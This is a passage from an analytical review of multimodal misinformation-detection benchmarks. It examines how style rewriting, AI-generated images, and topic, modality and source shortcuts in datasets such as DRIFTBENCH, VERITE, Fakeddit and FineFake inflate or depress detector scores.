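Li, Wu and colleagues describe this as a general bias towards answering "fake", but it appears clearly only in the three prompted models. CMIE and LEMMA became worse at classifying both real and fake posts. CMIE lost 21 points on real posts and 16 on fakes, and LEMMA lost slightly more on fakes than on real posts.

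GPT-4o-mini answered "fake" more often and also became worse at telling real posts from fake ones. In the usual signal-detection model, the fakeness scores of real and fake posts follow two normal curves of equal width. On that assumption, a detector as good as GPT-4o-mini was with the original photos would catch about 99% of fakes if it flagged 64% of real posts, but GPT-4o-mini caught 93%.

The paper's headline result, an average drop of 14.8% in F1, comes from this test. It matches the average percentage-point fall in macro F1 across the six detectors. GPT-4o-mini fell the most, from 83.2 to 61.2. Because this result comes from redrawing pictures, it is only weak evidence about the effect of rewriting in general.

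### Reworded text

Rewording the captions had far less effect than redrawing the pictures. For five of the six detectors, the share of real posts they got right changed by less than two points. Claude's share fell from 89.2% to 83.7%, or about 110 more false alarms. Doing both gave nearly the same results as redrawing the pictures alone, except for Claude, which got 45.4% right instead of 53.5%.

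These figures cover only real posts, because DRIFTBENCH contains no reworded fakes. The detailed results table uses the same row labels for real and fake posts, so the scores for fakes with invented captions appear in the rows for reworded text. In those rows, the share of fakes that CMIE catches falls from 88.2% to 75.1%, but this drop doesn't measure the effect of rewording, because the story itself changed.

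The rewording was also mild, since GPT-4o received no instruction about tone and a caption is only a sentence or so long. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) uses a much harsher method, from earlier work, on text-only news. A language model rewrites fake articles in the style of CNN or the New York Times, and real ones in the style of tabloids such as the National Enquirer. This reverses the usual link between style and truth, so a detector that relies on a sober tone should misclassify both real and fake articles. DRIFTBENCH shows that a light paraphrase does little harm, but not how the same detectors would handle a health rumour rewritten as a news-agency report.

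Training on several styles may reduce the problem. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a video detector that trains on each caption together with neutral, formal and sensational rewrites of it. All four versions have the same label, so tone alone no longer predicts it. Performance fell on both test datasets without the rewrites.

### What besides style could lower the scores

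Redrawing a photo also changes the evidence given to the general models, because their prompt includes the titles of web pages on which the picture has appeared. A news photo may have appeared on dozens of pages, but a new picture made by FLUX has appeared on none, and a search may return pages about similar-looking pictures. Some of the loss is therefore probably due to missing or misleading evidence.

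Li, Wu and colleagues treat this as part of the problem and call it "evidence-level drift". They found that accuracy fell as the evidence became less relevant. Misreading the post was the more common cause of errors on real posts, while poor evidence was the more common cause on fakes. They also planted false evidence among the search results, which further lowered the accuracy of every detector. But the main comparison changes the picture and its search results together. Giving the models a redrawn picture with the page titles of the original photo would show how much of the loss comes from the picture alone.

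A more basic difficulty is that DRIFTBENCH labels a true caption with a machine-made picture as real. A reader who sees a picture of firefighters under a news caption will assume that a photographer was there, and could fairly call the post misleading after learning otherwise. The prompt contains only the question of whether there is "misinformation between the given image and text", with no rule for machine-made pictures.

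Other datasets follow different rules. *MMFakeBench* and OmniFake, the dataset in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*, both count a true text with an AI-generated picture as fake. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025) sorts AI-generated pictures with titles into misinformation, satire and art, so the same technique can be harmless or harmful depending on its use. To show how much the rule matters, the next table scores the verdicts on DRIFTBENCH's redrawn pictures under both rules.

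| Detector | Accuracy if a true text with a machine-made picture is real | Accuracy if it is fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 64% | 51% |
| CMIE | 72% | 50% |
| SNIFFER | 74% | 48% |
| LEMMA | 69% | 36% |

GPT-4o-mini moves from fifth place to first, but every post in the second column is fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would score 100%. The new ranking therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is the best detector. It does mean that the false alarms in DRIFTBENCH are errors under only one of two defensible rules. The models' written explanations could show how often an artificial-looking picture counted against a post, but the paper's seven error categories cover only mismatches, invented claims and poor evidence.

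Labelling whether a post is true separately from whether it contains AI-generated material avoids the conflict. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* does this in Weibo26, a collection of 15,154 Chinese posts from 2024 to 2026, of which 9,571 contain generated text or a generated picture. As in DRIFTBENCH, a true story with a suitable generated picture counts as real. The networks trained on Weibo26 learned this rule fairly well. DAMMFND, for example, had an accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 90.2% on Weibo21 in the same paper.

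An image-only version of the paper's network told generated pictures from native ones 99.4% of the time. So generated pictures can carry traces that a trained network can easily find, and a detector that has learned to associate those traces with fakes will flag true posts that have them. When the researchers also trained the network on labels for generated content, its accuracy in judging truth rose for all six types of post.

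The general models in DRIFTBENCH predate the current generation (Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024), so the size of the drop is not an estimate for models in use now. A newer model might recognise more events without a web search, which would reduce false alarms. It might also be better at detecting artificial images, which would increase false alarms under this labelling rule.

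### Claims written by news organisations and by users

Style also varies without any rewriting, because news organisations and ordinary users write differently. In a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Rethinking Misinformation Detection*, Belanger (2026) tested whether language models detect misinformation better in one kind of writing than the other. The models received only text, so the results don't cover the images in a post.

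Belanger collected 1,032 claims of up to 300 characters, half from news organisations and half from users. Most come from the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social, and 41 of the news claims come from fact-checking sites. Each half covers health, politics and war, with 86 true and 86 false claims on each topic. Six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families labelled every claim, once with no examples in the prompt and once with four.

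Some claims are harder than others, and some models are better than others. To allow for both, Belanger used a mixed model, a type of regression that estimates the effects of interest while giving each claim and each language model its own adjustment:

```
log( p / (1 − p) ) = effects of writer, topic, prompt and their combinations
                     + adjustment for the claim
                     + adjustment for the language model
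```

Here p is the probability of a correct label. On health, the estimates were:

| Prompt | News-written claims | User-written claims | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four examples | 87.7% | 76.9% | 10.8 points |
| No examples | 75.8% | 69.9% | 5.9 points |

The examples helped with both kinds of claim, but they helped more with the news-written ones, so the gap widened even though two of the four examples were user-written.

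The gap between user-written and news-written claims depends on the topic. With examples in the prompt, the coefficient for user-written health claims is −0.70, which roughly halves the odds of a correct label. For war it is about −0.33, although the difference from health could be due to chance (p = 0.126). For politics, the coefficients add up to +0.31, so the models were, if anything, slightly better on user-written claims, and the difference from health is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Belanger concludes that models generally do better on news-written content, but the politics result casts doubt on that as a general rule.

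Differences between individual claims mattered more than who wrote them. The claim adjustments have a standard deviation of about 1.15, compared with 0.31 for the language models on the same scale. A typical difference in difficulty between two claims is larger than the effect of authorship on health.

Belanger suggests that language models learn mostly from text that conveys information as news does, while users often post to take part in a conversation or show which group they belong to. That may be right, but unlike DRIFTBENCH, the study compares different claims. A user may write about a less familiar treatment, or leave out a name or date that would make the claim checkable. If so, the models would do worse because of the claim's content rather than its tone. Rewriting each news claim in a user's style, and each user's claim as a news report, would separate the two explanations.

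The study is still useful alongside the transfer tests because it keeps the share of fakes at one half and limits the length of every claim. Its gap on health is far smaller than MVAE's largest drops between FineFake's platforms. The comparison is rough, since MVAE is a trained network and Belanger's models were prompted. Still, it suggests that writing style explains only part of the largest platform drops.

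### Human-made and AI-made falsehoods

A detector can also encounter a kind of falsehood that was absent from its training data. On DRIFTBENCH, SNIFFER detected 76.2% of the original out-of-context pairs, the kind of fake in its training set, but only 17.9% of the posts with an invented caption and a matching machine-generated image. It still detected 78.3% of invented captions paired with a genuine photo, so the matching image seems to have caused the misses. GPT-4o-mini, which had no training for this task, detected 64.2% of the fully invented posts.

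OmniFake combines human-made and AI-made falsehoods in one training set of 98,592 text-image pairs. Of these, 49,034 are real and 24,726 are misleading posts by people on Reddit. The remaining 24,832 are AI-made, with swapped faces, replaced backgrounds, fully generated pictures, altered headlines or several of these together. UMFDet, the detector trained on it, sorts pairs into five classes: real, human-made falsehood, altered picture, altered text, and both altered. It adds three subnetworks to a small multimodal language model, one each for real posts, human deception and AI-made content, and a router sends each post to one of them.

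UMFDet's F1 is 86.9 on human-made fakes but 66.5 on altered text, which it often mistakes for human-made deception. This confusion would not matter if the detector only had to label posts "real" or "fake". Removing its three subnetworks and their training losses lowers accuracy from 82.5% to 74.1%. Most of that difference comes from the losses, since adding the subnetworks alone raises accuracy by only 2.2 points, to 76.4%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of falsehood interfere with each other in a shared network.

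None of the paper's experiments trains a detector on human-made fakes and tests it on AI-made ones, or the reverse. OmniFake would suit such an experiment because it has almost equal numbers of both. One detector could train on human-made fakes, a second on AI-made fakes, and a third on an equal mix, with the same total number of fakes for each. Testing all three on both kinds would show whether mixed training helps or only prevents a blind spot like SNIFFER's.

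The paper's transfer tests show that covering both kinds of fake does not guarantee accuracy on other datasets. DGM4 contains news pairs with edited faces and text, much like some of OmniFake's. UMFDet's accuracy on DGM4 was 83.1% in the main comparison, presumably after training on DGM4, but 53.2% after training only on OmniFake. Two other detectors also lost about 33 points. On FineFake, whose fakes are human-made, UMFDet's accuracy was 53.6%. Its reported F1 on those fakes is 69.4, but the reported precision and recall give 62.7.

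The researchers also collected 100 current news items, and UMFDet classified 52 of them correctly, four more than the next-best detector. With so few items, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 42% to 62%.

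## What the datasets let a detector read instead of truth

Rewriting a post can show that a detector reacts to style, but not why it learned to. The cause is usually in the training posts. If real and fake posts differ in topic, wording or origin, a detector can learn those differences, and on a familiar source, a correct answer based on them scores the same as one based on judging the claim. One way to measure how much one of these differences reveals is to test how well a program can classify posts using that difference alone.

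### Guessing from the topic

The counts for Weibo21 by Feng and colleagues let us calculate the score of a program that sees only a post's topic and answers with the more common label for that topic.

| Topic | Real posts | Fake posts | Answer | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 143 | 93 | real | 143 |
| Military | 117 | 222 | fake | 222 |
| Education | 243 | 248 | fake | 248 |
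| Disasters | 184 | 591 | fake | 591 |
| Politics | 304 | 546 | fake | 546 |
| Health | 485 | 515 | fake | 515 |
| Finance | 959 | 362 | real | 959 |
| Entertainment | 1,007 | 440 | real | 1,007 |
| Society | 1,198 | 1,417 | fake | 1,417 |
| All posts | 4,640 | 4,434 | | 5,648 |

```
one answer per topic:      5,648 / 9,074 = 62.2%
"real" for every post:     4,640 / 9,074 = 51.1%
```

A program that uses only a post's topic, not its text or images, gains 11 points of accuracy on Weibo21. Li and Yu's slightly different counts for that dataset give 62.4% with the topic and 50.8% without it, and their counts for the older Weibo dataset give 63.9% and 53.2%. In FineFake, real posts outnumber fakes in all six topics, so knowing the topic doesn't raise accuracy.

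This kind of guessing scores better when topics are pooled, because the scores then compare posts from different topics. Within any one topic, the program gives every post the same answer, so its AUC is 0.5. On all of Weibo21, its AUC is 0.67 if it uses each topic's share of fakes as its fakeness score. AUC is based on pairs of one fake and one real post. About 85% of these pairs combine different topics, such as a fake disaster post and a real finance post, and the program ranks about 70% of those correctly. Similarly, its macro F1 is at most 0.43 within a topic and 0.61 on the pooled posts.

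Making the topics equal in size does not remove the clue, because the share of fakes still differs from topic to topic. In Weibo_Balanced, the version of Weibo21 with similar numbers of posts per topic, the program still reaches 63.5% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for giving every post the same answer. Researchers could build a test set with the same share of fakes in every topic, or calculate AUC separately for each topic and average the results.

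None of this explains most of a 92% accuracy. EGMD, the detector by Feng and colleagues, lost only about two points when it received random topic labels. But it could still have used topic as a clue, because the words of a post usually reveal its topic.

### Half of the post is enough

A detector should need both the text and the image of a post, at least when the post is false because of how the two are paired. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training small detectors on CLIP's vectors for the image, the text or both. The detectors are old now, but the results are mainly about the datasets.

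On VMU-Twitter, a dataset from a 2016 image-verification contest, accuracy was 83.7% using the picture alone. Adding the text lowered it to 80.5% with the simpler of two designs for combining them, and to 79.7% with the more elaborate one. These runs used the test posts to choose the settings, for comparability with earlier papers. With a separate validation set, accuracy was 81.0% using the picture alone and 77.3% using the picture and text.

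VMU-Twitter was likely to favour detectors that use pictures. Many of its pictures are edited, so the falsehood is in the picture itself, and its roughly 16,000 training tweets share only 410 pictures. The test set has 1,090 tweets but only 104 pictures, so the gap is also less certain than it looks. A three-point lead is about 35 tweets, and three or four pictures could account for all of them.

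On COSMOS, which has 1,700 pairs, the best text-only detector scored 72.6%, compared with 66.9% for the better of its two counterparts that also used pictures. The text-only lead was larger with only one of the other eight training sets. Across all nine, the text-only detectors led by an average of only 2% to 3% in relative terms, and they fell behind when the training fakes paired genuine photos with genuine captions from other stories. They led when the training fakes had altered or human-written false text, which suggests that they had learned patterns of wording.

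Papadopoulos and colleagues suspected that many fakes in these datasets are one-sided, meaning that either the image or the text contains the false claim and the other only illustrates it. They sorted 200 COSMOS pairs using Snopes's categories and found that 48% were one-sided. The gallstone post from earlier would also count, because the scan only illustrates a claim that is already complete in the text.

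### Using every picture and text twice

VERITE, the dataset that Papadopoulos and colleagues built in response, leaves out one-sided fakes and reuses its material. One of its fact-checks concerned a collapsed railway bridge, and it yields three pairs:

| Picture | Text | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge near Murmansk | It collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | true |
| Bridge near Murmansk | It collapsed in 2022, during the Russia-Ukraine war | miscaptioned |
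| Another collapsed bridge, in Chile | It collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | out of context |

A detector that sees only the picture has to give the top two pairs the same answer, so it gets at least one of them wrong. A detector that sees only the text has the same problem with the top and bottom pairs. VERITE has 338 true, 338 miscaptioned and 324 out-of-context pairs, which puts a ceiling on each:

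```
picture only:  at most (338 + 324) / 1,000 = 66.2%
text only:     at most (338 + 338) / 1,000 = 67.6%
```

These ceilings are well above the roughly 34% expected from guessing, because the false captions and the substitute pictures each appear only once. A detector could still recognise a false caption by its wording, so Papadopoulos and colleagues removed words such as "allegedly" and rewrote both captions in the same form, often beginning "An image shows". This mostly worked, as detectors given only the text scored between 33.1% and 43.7%, depending on the training data, and those given only the pictures never passed 37.5%. The best detector given both scored 52.1%, which is low, but it could not have reached that score by guessing from the text or the picture separately as easily as on COSMOS.

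The protection weakens if someone tests only part of VERITE. On the true and miscaptioned pairs alone, each caption appears once, and a text-only detector scored 64.8%, slightly better than its counterparts with pictures. Tests that keep all the pairs but ask only whether each is true or misleading have the same ceilings as above. GPT-4o's 78.7% on VERITE, and the 83.9% of the web-searching system DEFAME, are therefore out of reach for a model that uses only one half. (Neither figure rules out that GPT-4o had met some of the fact-checks in training.)

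### Measuring the bias of single posts

A dataset can contain both posts that can be judged largely from one modality (the text or the picture) and posts that require both, and an average hides this mixture. In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to sort individual posts automatically, calling a post biased if one modality largely decides the verdict. They compared three measures of this bias on posts from MMFakeBench and from Fakeddit, a very large Reddit dataset.

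"Modality benefit" compares detectors trained on the picture, the text and both. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit between players. V is the number of inputs a detector received if it was right, and 0 if it was wrong:

```
credit for picture = ½ [ V(picture) + V(both) − V(text) ]
credit for text    = ½ [ V(text) + V(both) − V(picture) ]
difference         = V(picture) − V(text)
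```

The post counts as balanced if the difference is zero. The score of the detector with both inputs cancels out, so the result depends only on whether the two single-input detectors were both right or both wrong. A post that can be classified correctly from either input alone therefore counts as balanced.

"Modality flow" sums how strongly the last attention layer of MiniCPM-V 2.6, a multimodal language model, draws on the picture and the text for the answer. "Causal effect" separates the main content of the picture and the text from the incidental content, then estimates which route to the verdict has the most influence, including routes that bypass either the picture or the text. A majority vote combines the three measures.

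Three annotators judged 300 posts from each dataset. They considered 75% of the Fakeddit posts and 74% of the MMFakeBench posts balanced, so a program that always answered "balanced" would agree with them about that often. The vote did modestly better, agreeing with them on 79.3% and 83.3%. The vote also depended heavily on the choice of detectors. When Lin and colleagues replaced one detector at a time, agreement ranged from 68.3% to 79.3% on Fakeddit and from 60.0% to 83.3% on MMFakeBench. With five of the six replacements, the vote did worse than the always-balanced program. The method does better than any of its three measures alone, but it is not yet reliable enough to clean a dataset without human checks.

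The 75% figure for Fakeddit also needs caution. Papadopoulos and colleagues manually checked 300 Fakeddit posts and judged that only about 14% were misinformation that depended on picture and text together. They call this a rough estimate, and they presumably sampled only misleading posts, since their percentages leave no room for true ones. In their tests on Fakeddit, a text-only detector was 90.9% accurate and an image-only detector was 90.1% accurate, so both must have been right on at least 81% of posts. All of those posts would count as balanced under modality benefit, even though the text or the picture alone was enough to classify them correctly.

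### Text-heavy and picture-heavy datasets

Multimodal language models can also rely heavily on either the text or the picture. Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Head-wise Modality Specialization within MLLMs for Robust Fake News Detection*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on the older Weibo dataset. The model's macro F1 was 94.3 with both text and picture, 89.2 with text alone and 31.9 with the picture alone.

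The three scores do not come from the same test. The 94.3 covers the full test set of 1,995 posts. For the other two, Qian and colleagues took 180 posts and labelled each half by hand, calling it fake only if it contained something false itself. A genuine photo from a fake post therefore counts as real. Of the 180 pictures, 134 were real by this rule and 46 were fake, which gives these scores for a program that ignores the picture:

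```
"real" every time:  macro F1 = (0.854 + 0) / 2 = 0.427
"fake" every time:  macro F1 = (0 + 0.407) / 2 = 0.204
```

Two task-specific networks in the same comparison have macro F1 scores of 0.4268 and 0.2035, exactly what a model would get by calling every picture real or every picture fake, so each almost certainly gave every picture the same label. A model would get Qwen's 0.319 if it called all 46 fake pictures fake, along with 119 of the 134 real ones. That is a poor result for judging whether a picture is genuine. But it doesn't show that Weibo's pictures carry no clue to the label of the *post*, because the annotators had relabelled them by whether the picture itself was genuine.

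The text score is easier to interpret. With 180 posts, an accuracy near 89% has a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 93%, so text alone came close to the full post. A training method that reserves some of the model's attention for the text and some for the picture raised the picture score to 60.6 and lowered the score on full posts by less than a point.

By contrast, Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, found that removing the image reduced accuracy more than removing the text on all three of their datasets. They trained 675 detectors by putting simple classifiers on top of existing text and image encoders.

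| Dataset | Accuracy lost without text | Accuracy lost without the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMFakeBench | 5.3 points | 10.0 points |
| MiRAGeNews | 8.5 points | 26.6 points |
| VLDBench | 3.5 points | 14.2 points |

MiRAGeNews consists of real and AI-generated news. Without pictures, accuracy fell sharply to about 62%, and much of that drop is probably because image generators leave traces that a classifier can learn easily. Some of it may also come from the classification cut-off, because the average AUC without pictures was still about 0.78. The text therefore carried more information than the accuracy suggests.

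Taken with Qian and colleagues' result, this means that whether pictures help or text is enough depends on the dataset. A detector trained on Weibo may have hardly learned to use whichever of the two, text or images, matters for judging AI-generated news.

### Labels that follow the source

Topic and modality are fairly weak clues compared with a post's origin. The COSMOS dataset took its true pairs from news organisations and its misleading ones from Snopes. NewsBag took real news from outlets such as the *Wall Street Journal* and fake news from the satirical sites *The Onion* and *The Poke*. The older Weibo dataset and GossipCop similarly draw their real and fake items from different sources. A detector can therefore get the label right by recognising a source's house style, without checking whether the claim is true.

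Fakeddit goes furthest in letting a detector read the source instead of truth, because its labels come from the subreddit (Reddit forum) where each post appeared, and nobody checked the posts individually. Posts from a forum for sharing edited photos, for example, are labelled as manipulated whatever each one claims. *r/Fakeddit* (2019) introduced the dataset, which has over a million posts labelled at three levels of detail. The finest level has six classes, including satire and manipulated content. Of these posts, 680,798 have both a picture and text, and 61% of those are labelled as misleading.

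Labelling posts by forum makes a huge dataset practical, but it also means that a detector could get every label right just by identifying the forum. Forums have their own jokes, title formats and kinds of picture, which is a likely reason why detectors reach about 90% with either text or pictures alone. The labels also cover many posts that aren't misinformation in the usual sense. These made up about 40% of the posts that Papadopoulos and colleagues examined, and were mostly memes, visual jokes and objects that seem to have faces.

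One of their detectors, trained on Fakeddit, scored 95.1% on that dataset. It scored only 57.9% on COSMOS, 55.9% on VERITE's true and miscaptioned pairs, and 51.5% on its true and out-of-context pairs, where guessing gives about 50%. The datasets also contain different kinds of falsehood, so the forum clue may not explain the whole drop. A cleaner test would train on some forums and test on others. If accuracy collapsed on new forums with the same kinds of fake, that would mean the detector had mostly learned to recognise the forums it trained on.

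FineFake's labels are much better. Zhou and colleagues had annotators judge every item, so an item's source does not determine its label. But the same kind of calculation shows that the source is still a strong clue to the label.

| Type of platform | Real items | Fake items | Answer | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official news | 4,138 | 215 | real | 4,138 |
| Social media | 3,895 | 1,105 | real | 3,895 |
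| Snopes | 2,474 | 5,082 | fake | 5,082 |
| All items | 10,507 | 6,402 | | 13,115 |

A program that uses only the type of platform correctly labels 13,115 of FineFake's 16,909 items, or 77.6%, compared with 62.1% for labeling every item "real". The language-model detectors that Li and Yu tested on FineFake scored between 75.7% and 81.1%, so several of them are about as accurate as the program that uses only platform type.

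The detectors may still have reached their scores without relying on the platform. It was not one of their inputs, and RAMM's AUC of 0.892 is clearly better than the 0.81 that the platform type alone would give. But detectors do struggle when all the items come from the same platform. Zhou and colleagues trained five networks on Snopes items from four topics and tested them on Snopes items about entertainment. The best network had an accuracy of 66.3%, while calling every item on Snopes fake would give 67.3%. The comparison is rough because the topic was new to the networks and the share of fakes in entertainment may differ from that in Snopes as a whole. Still, MVAE did no better on Snopes items after training on Snopes itself.

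The platforms are easy to tell apart. A detector can identify the official articles by their length, but that alone wouldn't raise accuracy. The gain depends on separating Snopes items from social-media posts, which are about equally short. The detector is more likely to separate these by wording, since a Snopes item is a fact-checker's summary of a claim and a tweet is in the poster's own words.

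### When the source is fair evidence

People judge news by its source too, and with good reason. Fewer than 5% of FineFake's items from official news sites are fake. Suppose a detector notices something in a post that is ten times as common in fakes as in real news. Combining that with FineFake's shares gives:

```
official news:  odds = 10 × 215 / 4,138   = 0.52   →  34% likely to be fake
social media:   odds = 10 × 1,105 / 3,895 = 2.84   →  74% likely to be fake
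```

A detector that ignored the difference between the two sources would make more mistakes, as long as the warning sign means the same thing in both. On this view, a detector that learns where posts come from has learned something true about the world.

That holds only if the clue exists when someone needs the verdict. A Snopes summary doesn't, because Snopes writes it after people have begun to doubt the claim. In FineFake, the whole gain from knowing the platform comes from answering "fake" on Snopes items. Without them, official news and social media both get the answer "real", and knowing the source improves only the ranking, with an AUC of about 0.68. Fakeddit's clue, the name of the forum, is available in time but of little use, since a reader on Reddit can already see it.

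A detector's reliability also depends on whether it is given the source or infers it from style. A web address or a verified account is hard to fake, but anyone can imitate a news agency's style. A detector that relies on style will accept false stories written like agency reports and reject true eyewitness reports with spelling mistakes.

The share of fakes must also match the setting where the detector is used. FineFake's official articles are those Snopes linked to, so the 5% that are fake is not an estimate for everything CNN or the *New York Times* publishes. Applying one platform's share to another is one reason detectors fail to transfer.

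Even a correct figure for the share of a source's posts that are fake can't separate two posts from that source. When a platform checks a thousand posts from unknown accounts, they all start with the same odds, so the detector has to work from the content. It also has to do so to catch a false story in a usually reliable newspaper, because the source suggests that the story is true. A developer can prepare for both cases by giving the detector the verified source as a separate input and publishing the source-only score next to the full score, along with the AUC within each source.
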